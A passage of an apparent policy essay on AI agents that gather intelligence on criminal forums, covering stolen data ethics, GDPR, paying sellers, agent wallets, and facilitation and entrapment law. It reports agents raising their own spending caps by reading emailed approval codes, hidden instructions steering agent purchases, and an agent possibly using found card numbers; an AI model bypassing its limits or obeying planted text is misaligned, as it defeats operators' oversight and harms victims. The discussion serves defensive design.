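Ienca and Vayena consider research on hacked data unethical by default but allow exceptions. The Register's *Is it OK to use stolen data?* (2021) lists their six requirements. Researchers must show that they could not have obtained the data by conventional methods and that the social value of the research clearly outweighs the possible harm. They should obtain consent from identifiable people or, if that is impossible, proceed only when the risk is minimal and the benefits are obvious. They must also protect privacy, record where the data came from, and submit the project to an ethics board.

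By their own account, the Patreon researchers did not meet the first requirement: "We want this data, but we don't need it." But the alternative, collecting pages from the site, would have given them an incomplete sample, and they had doubted whether they could draw firm conclusions from it. Whether researchers need stolen data therefore depends partly on how reliable their answer has to be.

Waldek and colleagues applied the same six requirements and reached the opposite conclusion. They used hacked data from the neo-fascist forum Iron March and the social network Gab to try to find out which online behaviour precedes far-right violence. The data covered more than 1,500 Iron March accounts and over 40 million Gab posts. Victoria University in Melbourne approved the study and waived the need for consent.

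The researchers make a strong argument for not seeking consent. They would have had to identify the users to ask permission, and identification was the harm they wanted to avoid. Contact might also have distressed people who had since left the movement and exposed the researchers to harassment. The team instead committed to replacing usernames, studying patterns rather than individuals, and avoiding or paraphrasing quotations. They would still tell the police about illegal activity that threatened public safety. They acknowledge that someone could still identify a user despite these precautions.

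The researchers' claim that the data is unique is stronger for Iron March than for Gab. Iron March has closed, and its members seem to have written without expecting outsiders to read their posts. Gab is still running, and the researchers say they could not collect its data otherwise because of its terms of service and technical defences against scraping. This is an odd reason to use a stolen copy, because those terms and defences show that Gab refused to be copied. The researchers also could not have argued that the data was already public when the hackers took it, because it included private posts, which were part of the reason they valued it.

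The hospital case differs from both studies because the people in the data could themselves benefit. Opening the sample may be the fastest way to warn them. But the company cannot ask the patients for permission without first finding out who they are. The hospital could reasonably authorise a limited check for its own patients, but it has no authority over another hospital's.

### Public benefit and reward for thieves

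The Panama Papers are probably the best-known example of leaked data benefiting the public. Europol, the European Union's police agency, used them to identify 3,500 criminals among the clients of the law firm whose files were leaked. Not every client had done something wrong, but the files exposed wrongdoing by many of the people in them. Stolen patient records expose patients' private information rather than wrongdoing, so the benefit of using them has to come from protecting those patients.

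One objection to using stolen data is that it makes the user complicit in the theft. *Should Internet Researchers Use Ill-Gotten Information?* (Douglas, 2018) argues that internet researchers who use ill-gotten information face the same ethical problems as those in other fields who do so. The most extreme example is the medical experiments that Nazi doctors performed on prisoners. *Indignity of Nazi data*, a 2024 paper on that debate, explains that using the results may endorse the methods, even unintentionally, especially if the user doesn't condemn them. For a utilitarian, there is no complicity if the use doesn't change the outcome.

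Even a utilitarian should worry about collecting stolen data, because the thieves can still profit from it. A seller on an active forum may benefit from attention, whereas Nazi doctors gain nothing when their experiments are cited today. If the forum shows how many members have downloaded a sample, agents from a dozen security companies could make the seller look popular by downloading it. Nobody seems to have measured this effect, and one download is unlikely to matter much. Paying the seller would reward them far more directly.

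Poor and Davidson ask who should decide whether research has a net public benefit, since researchers will nearly always claim that theirs does. A company with a paying client has at least as much reason to make that claim. Ienca wants an ethics committee to decide, even when the stolen data is freely available online, which would change the usual practice for public data.

### What changes when an agent handles the files

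An agent, like a person, may copy a leak before anyone has judged whether it should. In 2010 a group calling itself Goatse Security found that a web service run by the phone company AT&T would reveal iPad users' email addresses, and collected 114,000 of them. Thomas and colleagues criticise the group for taking far more personal data than it needed to prove the weakness was real. An agent told to verify a leak could easily treat a complete copy as the most thorough check. The operator should therefore block file downloads by default and have a person approve each exception, with a size limit.

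The agent may also send the records to another company, because many operators use a model that runs on its provider's computers. The provider then receives every page the agent reads and may store the text for a time, for example to detect misuse. Encrypting the operator's own disks does not prevent this. A contract can forbid the provider from keeping the text or training on it, and an operator can avoid the transfer by running a model on its own hardware, as DarkBot's researchers did. Most checks, however, can be done without giving the records to a language model. An ordinary program can read the file and return only the result to the agent.

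An agent that combines leaks can identify people even when one of the leaks omits names. Suppose the hospital sample gives each patient's date of birth, ZIP code and diagnosis but no name, while an older leak from a shop gives names, dates of birth and ZIP codes. In a typical ZIP code, most people are the only resident with their exact date of birth, so an agent that compares the two files can match names to many of the diagnoses. Thomas and colleagues cite several warnings that such techniques are often surprisingly powerful. A human analyst would have to think of the comparison and find the second file, but an agent with a large archive may make the comparison incidentally, because it is good at linking records. Operators can prevent this by keeping victims' records out of the searchable archive and forbidding the agent to compare one leak with another.

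Copies of stolen data may remain after an agent deletes the original file. Operators log what an agent does so they can check it later, and these logs ordinarily include the text the agent has read. Some agents also write notes for use in future tasks, and backups may preserve both the logs and the notes. A patient's name could then reappear months later in work for a different client.

Leaving the text of stolen files out of an agent's log makes it harder to find out why the agent made a mistake. For most purposes, the operator can log each file's address and size, the time, and what the agent did with the file. If investigators need the contents, the operator can put them in a separate encrypted store that the agent cannot search and that deletes them after a few days.

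### European data protection duties

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data even after a thief has published it. It covers organisations that process data in the Union or offer goods or services to people there, with fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It makes special provision for scientific research in the public interest, subject to safeguards such as encryption and data minimisation (collecting no more personal data than the purpose requires). A security company searching for one client's records would have difficulty showing that its work is scientific research.

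OSINT-FR, a French website about open-source intelligence, summarises CNIL's advice to companies that search for leaked data for clients. The client and the search company need a contract that sets out each one's responsibilities. The client may be able to rely on its legitimate interest in securing its systems, but must show that the search is necessary and does not override the rights of the people in the data. The search company must not bypass security measures, must immediately delete any data it was not looking for, and must set a time limit for keeping the rest. Only authorised, trained people should examine the final results. By the same reasoning, an outside model provider that receives the records would probably need a contract too.

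The advice not to target health data in searches is awkward for hospitals, which can hardly avoid such data when looking for their own stolen records. The GDPR also generally prohibits processing health data unless a specific exception applies, so a legitimate interest is not enough. However, a hospital can look for its records without searching for real patients. CNIL encourages organisations to plant invented entries, called canary tokens, in their databases before any theft occurs. If an agent later finds one of these invented patients on a forum, the hospital knows that the data is its own, and it has not exposed any real patient through its search terms.

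Canaries are much better at identifying a whole database than a small sample. If a hospital had planted 50 invented patients among 310,000 records, a random sample of 1,000 records would have only about a 15% chance of including one. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 930 invented patients, which could cause trouble in a working hospital. The Ohio hospital planted none, so it needs another method.

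### Images that are illegal to possess

Downloading stolen files indiscriminately can leave an operator in possession of indecent images of children. Thomas and colleagues noted in 2017 that possessing such images is an offence in many countries, including the US, the UK and Germany, and that the law generally makes no exemption for research. An ethics board cannot create an exemption by approving a project. The law may have changed since 2017, so an operator should check the current law in each country where it works.

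Child sexual abuse images raise a problem beyond legal risk. Many people consider each viewing a further abuse of the child, so the argument that the harm has already occurred fails for these images.

An agent that saves every attachment on a forum may eventually save an abuse image. It cannot rely on file names to avoid this, and a compressed archive can hide its contents until someone opens it. Software can compare files with lists of known abuse images, but usually only after the files have reached the operator's machine, and it can miss new images. If the agent sends an image to an outside model to identify it, the operator may also have distributed it.

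The safest approach is to load forum pages without images and to block archives, photographs and videos. If the agent still encounters material that may be illegal, it should stop without copying or describing it, and alert a named person who can contact the company's lawyers and the police. With these limits, the agent will miss some intelligence, such as the payment details that LURE found inside images. The operator loses very little when the stolen data is a hospital's patient records, because these normally come as text or a spreadsheet.

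### A free sample of 1,000 records

According to the forum, the hospital sample is a plain spreadsheet with columns for name, date of birth, admission date and diagnosis. The column titles are too general to identify the hospital's software. The company could save the whole file, check part of it, or only note that it exists.

| | Save the whole sample | Check 20 records against hashes | Note that the sample exists |
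|---|---|---|---|
| Records copied | 1,000 | 1,000, for a few minutes | None |
| Records a person or language model can read | 1,000 | None | None |
| What the company keeps | 1,000 patient records | 20 hashes | The address and the date |
| Can it identify the hospital? | Yes, if the client looks up the patients | Very probably | No |

Saving everything would give the company far more data than it needs. If the records came from one of the other three hospitals, saving them would also be unfair to the patients, because the company would have no agreement with that hospital, and sending the file to the client would reveal one hospital's patient records to another.

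The second option uses a hash, a fixed-length code that a program calculates from a piece of text. The same text always gives the same code, but nobody can directly turn the code back into the text. The hospital calculates a hash from each patient's name and date of birth and gives the company the list of hashes. On an isolated machine, an ordinary program opens the sample spreadsheet, picks 20 records at random, hashes the same two fields and counts how many match the hospital's list. It then deletes the spreadsheet. The agent learns only the count, and no text from the sample enters its log.

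Simple hashes would not protect the patients well, because anyone who obtained the list could hash common names with every possible date of birth and look for matches. The hospital should use a keyed hash, which mixes a secret key into each calculation, and the company should delete the key and the hospital's list after the check.

Checking twenty records should be enough, even though some people have been patients at more than one hospital. If the sample came from a neighbouring hospital and 30% of that hospital's patients also appear in the client's records, the program would find about six matches on average, with about a 1 in 23,000 chance of finding 15 or more. If the sample came from the client's own database and spelling differences prevented one match in 20, the program would find at least 15 matches more than 99.9% of the time.

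The check still copies all 1,000 records, if only for a few minutes, because the forum offers the sample as a single file. It also cannot prove that the seller holds the other 309,000, and a dishonest seller might have reused records from an old breach. The program can partly guard against reused records by reporting the most recent admission date in the file, which does not identify anyone by itself.

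If few records match, the company can keep the 20 keyed hashes for a short time. The other hospitals could each hash their own patients' details with the same key and look for matches, so nobody would need to send them the spreadsheet. The hashes still relate to real patients, so the company should protect them and set a date for deleting them.

Only noting that the sample exists would be the right choice if the hospital had already found the break-in, if it could not supply hashes, or if the seller offered an archive of unknown files. But the hospital has searched its systems and found nothing conclusive, so the company has a good reason to do more. The company's lawyers approve the check, the analyst approves the single download, and the hospital supplies the hashes that afternoon.

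Nineteen of the 20 records match. The most recent admission was 16 days before the advertisement appeared, so the theft is recent. The hospital's director asks whether the company could buy the full set before anybody else does.

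## Paying criminals: purchases, entry fees and sanctions

While the company considers the director's question, the seller asks $6,000 for a copy of the records, or $20,000 to sell them to nobody else. So far the company has read posts, asked one question and checked a free sample, but paying would make it a customer.

Market participation means giving people on a criminal site something they value. It includes buying goods or data and paying entry fees, as well as things an agent can do without money, such as trading information, leaving reviews and otherwise building a seller's reputation.

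### Entry fees and reviews

Researchers studying 23 underground forums for *You Can Tell a Cybercriminal by the Company they Keep* paid to register at two and bought premium subscriptions at five others. Neither registration cost more than $100, and a month's premium access often cost about $10, so they probably spent no more than about $250 in total. Before paying, they checked what members of other forums said about the ones that charged. They argued that leaving out paid content would have undermined the study, and their ethics board approved.

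The argument for paying an entry fee is reasonable when a study compares forums, because leaving out the ones that charge would distort the result. It is weaker when a company is looking for one listing, which may also appear somewhere free. The fee also helps the administrators cover the cost of running the market, which benefits every seller there a little.

*Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017) reports that entering a criminal market it calls RuMarket took about six months, partly because the researchers' invented member had to become known among hackers. An agent could maintain dozens of such identities at once, and other members would give weight to what they wrote. A post such as "fast delivery, would buy again" would help the seller find the next customer. Even a truthful complaint helps the market by steering criminals towards sellers who deliver, so an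 operator should forbid all reviews.

### Whose data is for sale

The Department of Justice sorts the legal risks of buying stolen data by who owns the data, what kind of data it is, and who is selling it. It assumes the buyer is either the owner or a security company acting with the owner's permission.

Buying back one's own data usually carries little risk of federal prosecution, but it is often a bad bargain. The seller may take the money and send nothing, sell further copies, or have no control over copies others already hold. The file may contain malware, and the payment may fund further crime. A cheated buyer has little recourse against an anonymous seller abroad, who may expect the buyer to be too reluctant to report the loss.

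The file may also contain other victims' records. If the buyer did not know this and had no reason to know, prosecution is unlikely. A buyer who discovers such records should promptly set them aside, stop reading them, and either give them to the police or tell their owner, or do both. The Department also warns buyers not to demand a purchase or any other favour in exchange for returning the records. A security company that told a neighbouring hospital "we have your patients' records and would like to discuss our services" could look like an extortionist.

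An instruction to stop reading is harder for an agent to follow than for a person. An analyst might notice an unfamiliar hospital's name in the first few rows, but an agent may have loaded thousands of rows into its model by then. An ordinary program should therefore separate the client's records from everyone else's before the agent sees any of them. The agent's log could also make it hard for the operator to argue that it had no reason to expect mixed data, for example if the log shows that the agent read the seller's advertisements for three other hospitals.

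### What kind of data it is

Many of the federal laws on stolen passwords, account numbers and personal details apply only to people who intend a further crime, such as fraud. A defender without that intent is unlikely to face charges, but knowingly buying someone else's data without permission risks an investigation.

The rules on trade secrets are stricter. Buying a trade secret by accident does not break the law, but buying one knowingly can if the buyer uses it to benefit someone other than its owner and knows that this will harm the owner. The owner can also sue. Suppose a manufacturer hires a company to look for leaks of the manufacturer's designs, and the company's agent finds a rival's designs in the same archive. If the agent summarizes the whole archive for the manufacturer, both the company and the manufacturer could be in legal trouble.

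Defenders also buy malware and details of security flaws to detect the malware or fix the flaws. This is not generally illegal without criminal intent, but merely possessing spyware may violate the Wiretap Act if its main use is to intercept communications secretly. The Department advises talking to the police before buying anything of that kind. An agent should not buy it by itself, because an advertisement may not reveal what the software mainly does.

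### Who is selling it

The seller's identity is usually the hardest thing to establish. A buyer who knows that the seller belongs to a designated foreign terrorist organisation commits a crime by paying, even if it only wants its own data back. The United States has also imposed sanctions on Iranian, North Korean and Russian individuals and organisations, some of them for hacking. Breaking these sanctions is a crime only if the violation is wilful, which is difficult to prove when the buyer paid a stranger who used a false name.

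Civil liability, however, can be strict, so a company may have to pay a penalty even if it did not know who the seller was. The maximum penalty rose to $377,700 in January 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *Treasury Raises Sanctions Fines to Keep Up with Inflation* (2025). It stayed there in 2026 because a government shutdown prevented publication of the inflation figures needed to adjust it, as Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* explains.

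Sanctions regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile set the maximum penalty at the fixed sum or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A $10 subscription therefore carries the same maximum as a $100,000 purchase, although the Treasury considers several factors before deciding what to impose.

The Department recommends a compliance programme that checks foreign parties against the Treasury's sanctions list. An agent could run that check before every payment, but searching for a forum nickname will rarely find anything. The list includes some cryptocurrency addresses, but a seller can create a new one in seconds. An agent has good reason to stop if it finds a match, but finding none is only weak evidence that the payment is lawful.

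### Test purchases that led to spammers' banks

The best argument for paying criminals is that researchers can learn some facts only by doing so. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) investigated where defenders could do the most damage to the business behind spam email. They collected nearly a billion web addresses advertised in spam between August and October 2010, and traced many of them to 45 sales programmes for medicines, replica luxury goods and software.

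Crawling the sites showed the researchers who hosted them and who had registered their domain names, but not which banks received the customers' money. To find out, the researchers attempted 120 purchases, of which 76 were authorised and 56 settled. They used a different prepaid Visa card for each one and had an arrangement with the card issuer that let them see the transaction records.

The 76 transactions led to only 13 banks. Three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the advertised goods, weighted by spam volume. That figure assumes that each programme used the same bank across all its sites, which the test purchases mostly confirmed. Spammers could replace a web host cheaply within hours or days, but replacing a merchant account took much more time and trouble. Crawling would have missed this weak point, because a card customer cannot see the merchant's bank before buying. LURE,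 by contrast, collected payment details from its targets without paying them.

The researchers designed the purchases with their university's lawyers. They ordered only non-prescription products, such as herbal remedies, from the pharmacies. They bought only software they already had a licence for, and they told its publisher what they were doing. They used none of the goods and planned to destroy nearly all of them. No programme received more than $277, so the total must have been below $12,500.

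Levchenko and colleagues' ethics board did not consider their project suitable for review because it involved no human subjects. The decision to pay possible criminals therefore rested on the researchers' "own subjective evaluation", with some oversight from the university's lawyers and administration. A board concerned with everyone the research might harm would have had good reason to review the project.

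### Buying 120,000 fake Twitter accounts

Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013), in *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, went further and bought fake Twitter accounts from bulk sellers. Over ten months they placed 144 orders with 27 merchants. The merchants filled 140 orders and, after replacing some duplicates, supplied 121,027 accounts at a median price of four cents each. The project cost "more than $5,000" according to Krebs on Security (2013) and "just under $5,000" according to SC Magazine's *Twitter accounts created to spread spam malware are easy to create*.

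Someone who only watches Twitter can identify a fake account once it starts sending spam. By buying accounts, the researchers obtained them while they were still dormant and knew which merchant had sold each one. They used these accounts to learn the patterns that each merchant's software left during registration, and found several million more accounts that matched. Twitter then disabled 95% of the accounts the 27 merchants had registered.

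Immediately afterwards, 90% of newly bought accounts were already suspended when they arrived. Two weeks later the figure had fallen to 54%, so the merchants were recovering. Even so, few other uses of $5,000 seem to have done as much against spam.

Twitter, the company being abused, had given permission for the purchases. The researchers also bought only from merchants who advertised publicly, contacted them no more than a sale required, and never logged in to the accounts. They looked at personal data only on Twitter's premises. They did not buy the Facebook and Google accounts that the merchants sold, because those companies had not given permission.

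These safeguards did not prevent all harm. Some merchants created accounts to order, so buying from them directly caused new abusive registrations. The researchers left the passwords unchanged, and merchants resold about 6% of the accounts (roughly 7,000) to other customers, typically within five days. One merchant tried to sell the researchers the same 1,000 accounts three times.

### Small purchases or a flat ban

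Together these studies make a good case for allowing some small purchases. The payments were small compared with the sellers' income. Thomas, McCoy and colleagues estimate that the merchants earned between $127,000 and $459,000 from Twitter accounts in a year, so the researchers' $5,000 was equivalent to 1% to 4% of that. In return, defenders gained knowledge they could use against the whole trade, so a flat ban on purchases would mainly have protected the merchants.

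Supporters of a ban can reply that every payment still funds a criminal, and that demand encourages the next theft. This objection is stronger for stolen records than for a fake watch, because the thief's next supply comes from another hospital's patients. Buying the first hospital's records doesn't take them off the market either, since the seller keeps a copy. A ban is also easier to check than a rule that allows small, useful purchases, because an agent or an eager analyst can describe nearly any purchase that way.

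Researchers can sometimes learn about sales without buying. *Know Your Cybercriminal* (2023) examined a market for stolen user profiles, which criminals use to impersonate people online. The market removed a profile from its listings only when someone bought it or reserved it for 30 minutes, so crawlers recorded new profiles and checked for six days whether they had disappeared. Over 161 days the researchers followed about 12,000 profiles and estimated the market's sales from the listings alone. This method would not have shown whether the profiles worked or where the money went, but the researchers were not studying either.

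A complete ban on purchases goes too far, given what the two purchase studies achieved. A ban on buying stolen personal data is much easier to defend, with a rare exception for an owner that needs its own data and has no other way to find out what it needs to know. Before buying other goods, the operator should show that reading would not answer the question and set a spending limit. It should also get permission from any company being abused, as the Twitter researchers did.

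### How small payments add up

The case for small purchases depends on the total staying small, and automation makes that less likely. Suppose an agent covers 230 forums, ten times as many as *You Can Tell a Cybercriminal by the Company they Keep*, and pays similar fees at the same proportion of them. As a rough estimate, it would pay up to $100 each to register at 20 forums and about $10 a month each to subscribe to 50 others. A researcher could cancel after one month, but a company looking for new threats would keep paying.

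| First-year payments | One operator | 100 operators |
|---|---|---|
| 20 registrations at $100 | $2,000 | $200,000 |
| 50 subscriptions at $10 a month | $6,000 | $600,000 |
| Total | $8,000 | $800,000 |

No single payment exceeds $100, but 100 operators would together pay more than the highest estimate of what the 27 Twitter merchants earned in a year. Each subscription forum would receive $12,000 a year from them. The total is sensitive to the assumptions, because $100 is an upper limit for registration and many operators could share one archive instead of subscribing separately. Even if every fee were halved, the operators would still pay $400,000 in total, though each would see only its own $4,000.

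The risk of breaking sanctions also grows with the number of recipients. Nobody knows how many forums belong to people under American sanctions. If one in 100 did, an agent that paid 70 forums would have about a 50% chance of paying at least one sanctioned owner, compared with about 7% for a human researcher who paid seven.

### Whether an agent should hold money

Agents can already spend money. In March 2026, Trust Wallet released a kit that lets them make cryptocurrency payments under rules the user sets (OECD, *Trust Wallet Launches AI Agent Kit for Autonomous Crypto Transactions*, 2026). In November, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets agents pay merchants but requires a person to approve every purchase.

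Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, argues that requiring approval for each purchase will not last and should not, because an agent under that requirement only makes checkout faster. That may be right for holiday bookings, but a slow process is an advantage when the payment goes to criminals, because the operator may need time to check the recipient, ask a lawyer and consider not paying. Wagman also points out that permission to spend money does not guarantee good judgement in spending it, and no settled rule determines who bears the loss when an agent stays within its budget but misreads its instructions.

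A spending cap is the usual compromise. *APEX* (2026), a design for agents that pay for online services, checks each payment against request limits and a daily budget. *AESP* (2026) adds weekly and monthly budgets, an emergency freeze, and a biometric check before anyone raises the budget. These controls would limit the damage from a mistake like the one described in the OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026). When a social media user asked a trading bot for a small donation, it irreversibly sent its entire holding, worth $441,000.

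A spending cap works only if the agent cannot change it. Jungco (2026), in *AI Agents Bypassed Spending Limits*, reports that agents raised their own cryptocurrency caps by using approval codes sent by email. An approval code doesn't protect the cap if the agent can read the mailbox it is sent to. A cap also doesn't control who receives the money, which is often the main danger on a criminal site. A limit of $100 per payment would have allowed every payment in the calculation above.

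Better payment records would not solve this problem either. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses cryptographic signatures to record what a user authorised. According to Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), these records can show what information each party received, but they don't help when an agent buys something the user did not approve. On a criminal market, criminals write the product descriptions, and *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) describes how instructions hidden in a description can steer an agent's choice before it signs. The signature is then valid, but the purchase is not what the user wanted.

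None of this evidence comes from agents paying on criminal sites, and the ordinary shops and wallets it does cover are probably easier places to work. It supports different arrangements for different kinds of payment:

| | No wallet | Spending cap | Human approval of each payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent can do alone | Report a price | Pay anyone, up to the limit | Prepare a payment |
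| Main weakness | May miss an offer that expires quickly | Limits the amount but not the recipient | A busy person may approve without checking |
| Reasonable use | All criminal sites, by default | Lawful suppliers, such as data services | Rare purchases that lawyers have cleared |

The best default is to give a collection agent on criminal sites no wallet. The operator loses little, because a purchase worth making there usually justifies an hour of a person's time. When a purchase is justified, a person should make it from a separate account that holds only the agreed sum. *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (2025) observes that payment systems have traditionally relied on the presence of a human, which this arrangement preserves. It also fits existing US law, under which an agent's wallet cannot be held responsible, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for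 Their Mistakes* (2026).

An agent without a wallet may still have ways to pay. An archive of criminal posts may contain working card numbers, and the agent might try one to finish its task. It could also promise to pay, or offer information instead of money. The operator should block payment forms in the agent's browser and keep outgoing messages under human control.

### The seller's price

The director wants to pay the $20,000, which comes to about six cents per patient. If the payment kept anyone else from getting the records, it would be hard to call that a bad use of money.

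The Department's three questions leave much uncertain. Since 19 of the 20 sampled records matched, most of the data probably belongs to the hospital, which could authorise the purchase. But nobody has checked the other 309,000 records, and some may come from elsewhere. The data is also health data, and the guidance does not cover health privacy law. A search of the Treasury's sanctions list for the seller's nickname finds nothing, but the seller could still be under sanctions.

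The seller's promise of exclusivity gives the hospital little protection. The seller may already have sold copies since the advertisement appeared, and any registered member can still download the sample. The hospital could not verify that the seller had deleted anything. Merchants have resold Twitter accounts worth four cents each, and a seller with a $6,000 file has much more reason to do the same.

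The $6,000 copy has a clearer use, because it would show exactly which patients to warn, but the hospital can warn them without it. The hospital knows who its patients are, and the sample gives the date of a recent admission, so it can warn everyone whose record was in the system by then and look for the break-in around that time. Some patients may worry unnecessarily if the thief took only part of the database, but that is better than paying the thief for a more accurate list.

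The company advises the hospital not to pay. The seller's message includes a cryptocurrency address, which the analyst sends to the FBI along with the price and the text of the offer. Meanwhile, the agent has drafted a $12,000 counter-offer, which it has no way to send or pay.

Two days later the seller changes the advertisement to offer the records free to anyone who can write a convincing email to the hospital's staff.

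## Helping, inducing and failing to prevent crime

The seller's new offer is in effect a competition, and the winning email could give the seller a new way into the hospital. A collection agent could write a very good one in seconds. If the agent won, the company would get the full set of records without paying, and the hospital might well suffer a second break-in.

Facilitation means making a crime easier, more likely or more profitable, intentionally or not. An agent that improved another member's competition entry would be assisting a crime somebody had already planned. If it offered $500 for the best entry, it would be inducing people who might otherwise have ignored the competition to enter. An agent that only read the entries would have done neither, but its operator would still be at fault if the operator told nobody about them. Limits on what an agent writes can prevent it from assisting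 or inducing a crime, but they don't ensure that anyone passes on a warning.

### What American law counts as assistance

The US Department of Justice warns that an active member of a criminal forum can quickly become involved in crime. Members talk more freely to people they trust, and newcomers may have to earn that trust by offering information, services or tools that criminals can use.

Under federal law, a person aids and abets a crime by taking a step that furthers it, intending to make it easier to commit. The step may be lawful in itself. In the Department's example, a practitioner gives forum members technical advice about malware, knowing that it will help them break into a network. If they do so, the practitioner may have committed an offence, even without intending to help with that particular crime.

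A conspiracy is an agreement to commit a crime, and it can be an offence even if the crime never happens. The general federal statute also requires at least one conspirator to do something towards the crime, but the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act does not. A practitioner who neither intends the crime nor really agrees to it is not a conspirator, but a message such as "I'm in, send me the list" would look like agreement to anyone who read the log.

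Both offences depend on what a person knew and intended, which is hard to apply when software wrote the message. The operator may not have known that its agent was advising a thief. But the log could show that the agent had read the whole plan before it answered, and the Department expects investigators to infer intent partly from circumstantial evidence. It is unclear whether a court would treat the operator as knowing what its agent had read.

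The Department advises against giving any "true, accurate, or useful information" that could advance a crime. This may be harder for a language model than for an analyst, because developers train models to answer questions correctly and helpfully. If a member asks why a script keeps failing, the model may reply with a working one.

False answers aren't a safe alternative. Bad advice about ransomware could make a victim's files unrecoverable. Mistakes in a public thread also tempt other members to correct them, so a false answer from the agent may still lead someone to post the right one.

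### Questions that teach other readers

A question can have the same effect. In the thread that Bossi and colleagues started about CAPTCHAs, DarkBot asked a member which instructions worked best for creating GitHub accounts with Gemini. The member, who was already doing this, explained which version of the model to use and how to phrase the request. Both the researchers and everyone else who opened the thread learned how the method worked.

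Another conversation, on Dread, is more troubling. Someone who could not get past eBay's login codes asked for advice, and a member told them to learn to "spoof" the code, which was too vague to be much use. The bot asked what that meant, and the member described how to trick an account holder into revealing the code. The original poster got a usable answer to a criminal question, probably because the bot had asked for details.

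Questions can also help a seller. DarkBot asked a seller of stolen identity records whether they could sort the records by date. The seller said yes and added that new records came in daily, which would interest buyers as much as defenders.

DarkBot's designers told it not to give procedural instructions or encourage specific actions, but that rule covers only the bot's own questions. In all three threads, other members supplied the information that could help a criminal. Criminals could also read every public disclosure that the researchers counted as a gain for defenders.

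One reply is that criminals already know most of this. *Ethical Dilemmas in Take-down Research* (Moore and Clayton, 2011) quotes an 1853 book on locks: "Rogues are very keen in their profession". That is probably true of the forum member who answers a question, but less true of the beginners who read forums to learn.

Moore and Clayton didn't rely on this argument in their work on phishing, in which criminals use fake websites to collect passwords. One group ran each fake site on at least five servers at once, in case some went down. The researchers' figures showed that this was more than the group needed, but Moore and Clayton chose not to point this out. The criminals didn't notice and kept using the extra servers, which made their sites easier to detect. Bossi and colleagues restrict access to DarkBot's code but print the CAPTCHA exchange in their paper.

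An agent can often learn what a defender needs by asking about the scale of a problem instead of the method behind it. Asking "Does that still work?" would have confirmed that GitHub had a problem without prompting anyone to explain how to cause it. Asking for the method privately would keep it from other readers, but would require the private conversations that DarkBot's rules exclude.

### A virtual child called Sweetie

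Entrapment happens when police, or people working for them, lead someone to commit a crime that the person would not otherwise have committed. Defendants in American courts can raise it as a defence. European human rights law similarly protects people against what it calls police provocation.

In 2013 the Dutch charity Terre des Hommes created Sweetie, a computer-animated ten-year-old girl from the Philippines, to find adults who pay children for sexual acts over a webcam. Its researchers posed as her in chat rooms for ten weeks. *Sweetie 2.0* (van der Hof, Georgieva and colleagues, 2019) reports that the researchers identified 1,000 people in 71 countries, using public information such as Facebook accounts, and gave the files to Europol.

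The researchers could hold only a few conversations at a time, while real victims receive up to 200 sexual approaches an hour. The charity therefore commissioned Sweetie 2.0, a chatbot that holds the conversations itself, builds a profile of each person who contacts it, and can warn them of the legal consequences of going further. Van der Hof and colleagues describe it as fully autonomous, but Stănilă, in *Memories of the Future* (2020), calls it a hybrid that depends partly on people.

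Van der Hof and colleagues compared the law in 19 jurisdictions, starting with whether a sexual approach to a virtual child is a crime. If it isn't, police would find it hard to justify using the Sweetie 2.0 chatbot. According to Stănilă's summary of a 2016 version of this analysis, Sweetie 2.0 did not meet the legal requirements for an investigative tool. National rules on undercover agents assume that the agent is human, and it was doubtful whether an avatar could count as a victim. Leiden University (2016) reported that the research had renewed the Dutch justice ministry's interest in changing the law, but the proposals at that time covered only attempts to lure a child to a meeting.

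When people were operating Sweetie, the lack of a real child did not prevent a conviction. In October 2014 an Australian man pleaded guilty in Brisbane to three charges after sending Sweetie obscene pictures of himself and keeping images of child abuse on his computer. According to HuffPost UK's *Australian Convicted For Web Sex With Fake 'Sweetie' CGI Child*, the judge said it was "good enough" in law that the man believed he was talking to a nine-year-old girl.

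Press reports of his sentence differ. The Daily Beast's *1st conviction in fake girl sex sting* (2014) says he was sentenced to two years but would probably not go to jail because he had already spent eight months in detention. HuffPost UK reports a 12-month correction order.

### How passive a lure has to be

The Norwegian paper *Conceptualizing an AI-based Police Robot for Preventing Online Child Sexual Exploitation* (Sunde and Sunde, 2022) examines how a police chatbot could pose as a child without provoking crimes. It applies the European Court of Human Rights' test of whether the police remained essentially passive. The proposed bot, PrevBOT, would have to wait for others to approach it and then answer neutrally. The police would also need reasonable grounds to suspect crime in a chat room before using the bot there. A child's profile might itself be a provocation in a forum designed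 for adults.

Sunde and Sunde also cite *Eurofinacom v France* (2004), in which police posed as customers of a website they reasonably suspected of offering prostitution. The court did not consider this to be incitement, because the business was already running.

The same reasoning applies to people who sell stolen data. An agent that asks about records already on sale has not induced their theft. But asking the seller of the hospital's data for more, as the agent's draft message did, would have invited another theft. DarkBot came close to inviting one when it posed as a regular customer of someone with live access to a company's database.

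A badly worded question is more serious when it is automated, because a chatbot that uses the same provocative opening in every conversation could spoil thousands of cases, while a police officer who pushes too hard may spoil only one.

### Private stings and the limits on police

Terry O'Gorman, president of the Australian Council for Civil Liberties, objected that Terre des Hommes had set up an entrapment scenario without facing the prohibitions that bind police. After the Brisbane case, Vice reported that he had called its approach "almost vigilante".

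Anthony Dillof, a law professor at Wayne State University in the United States, told Vice that the defendant could not have pleaded entrapment because the defence covers only the actions of government agents. He was uneasy about stings that offer more temptation than the target would probably meet elsewhere, and said that a private group could in theory be liable as an accomplice. A private operator that induces a crime may therefore leave the target without an entrapment defence and risk prosecution itself.

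Terre des Hommes had a good reason to act, because hardly anyone else was doing so when it began, and it could document only six successful prosecutions worldwide. Its ten weeks in chat rooms showed that offenders were easy to find, which is a strong argument for more police work but a weaker one for continued private stings. Europol said at the time that only law enforcement should carry out investigations that use intrusive surveillance. In DutchNews.nl's *Terre des Hommes paedophile entrapment ads ‘not a good idea’* (2019), a Dutch police spokeswoman warns that courts may not always admit evidence the charity gathers by such methods.

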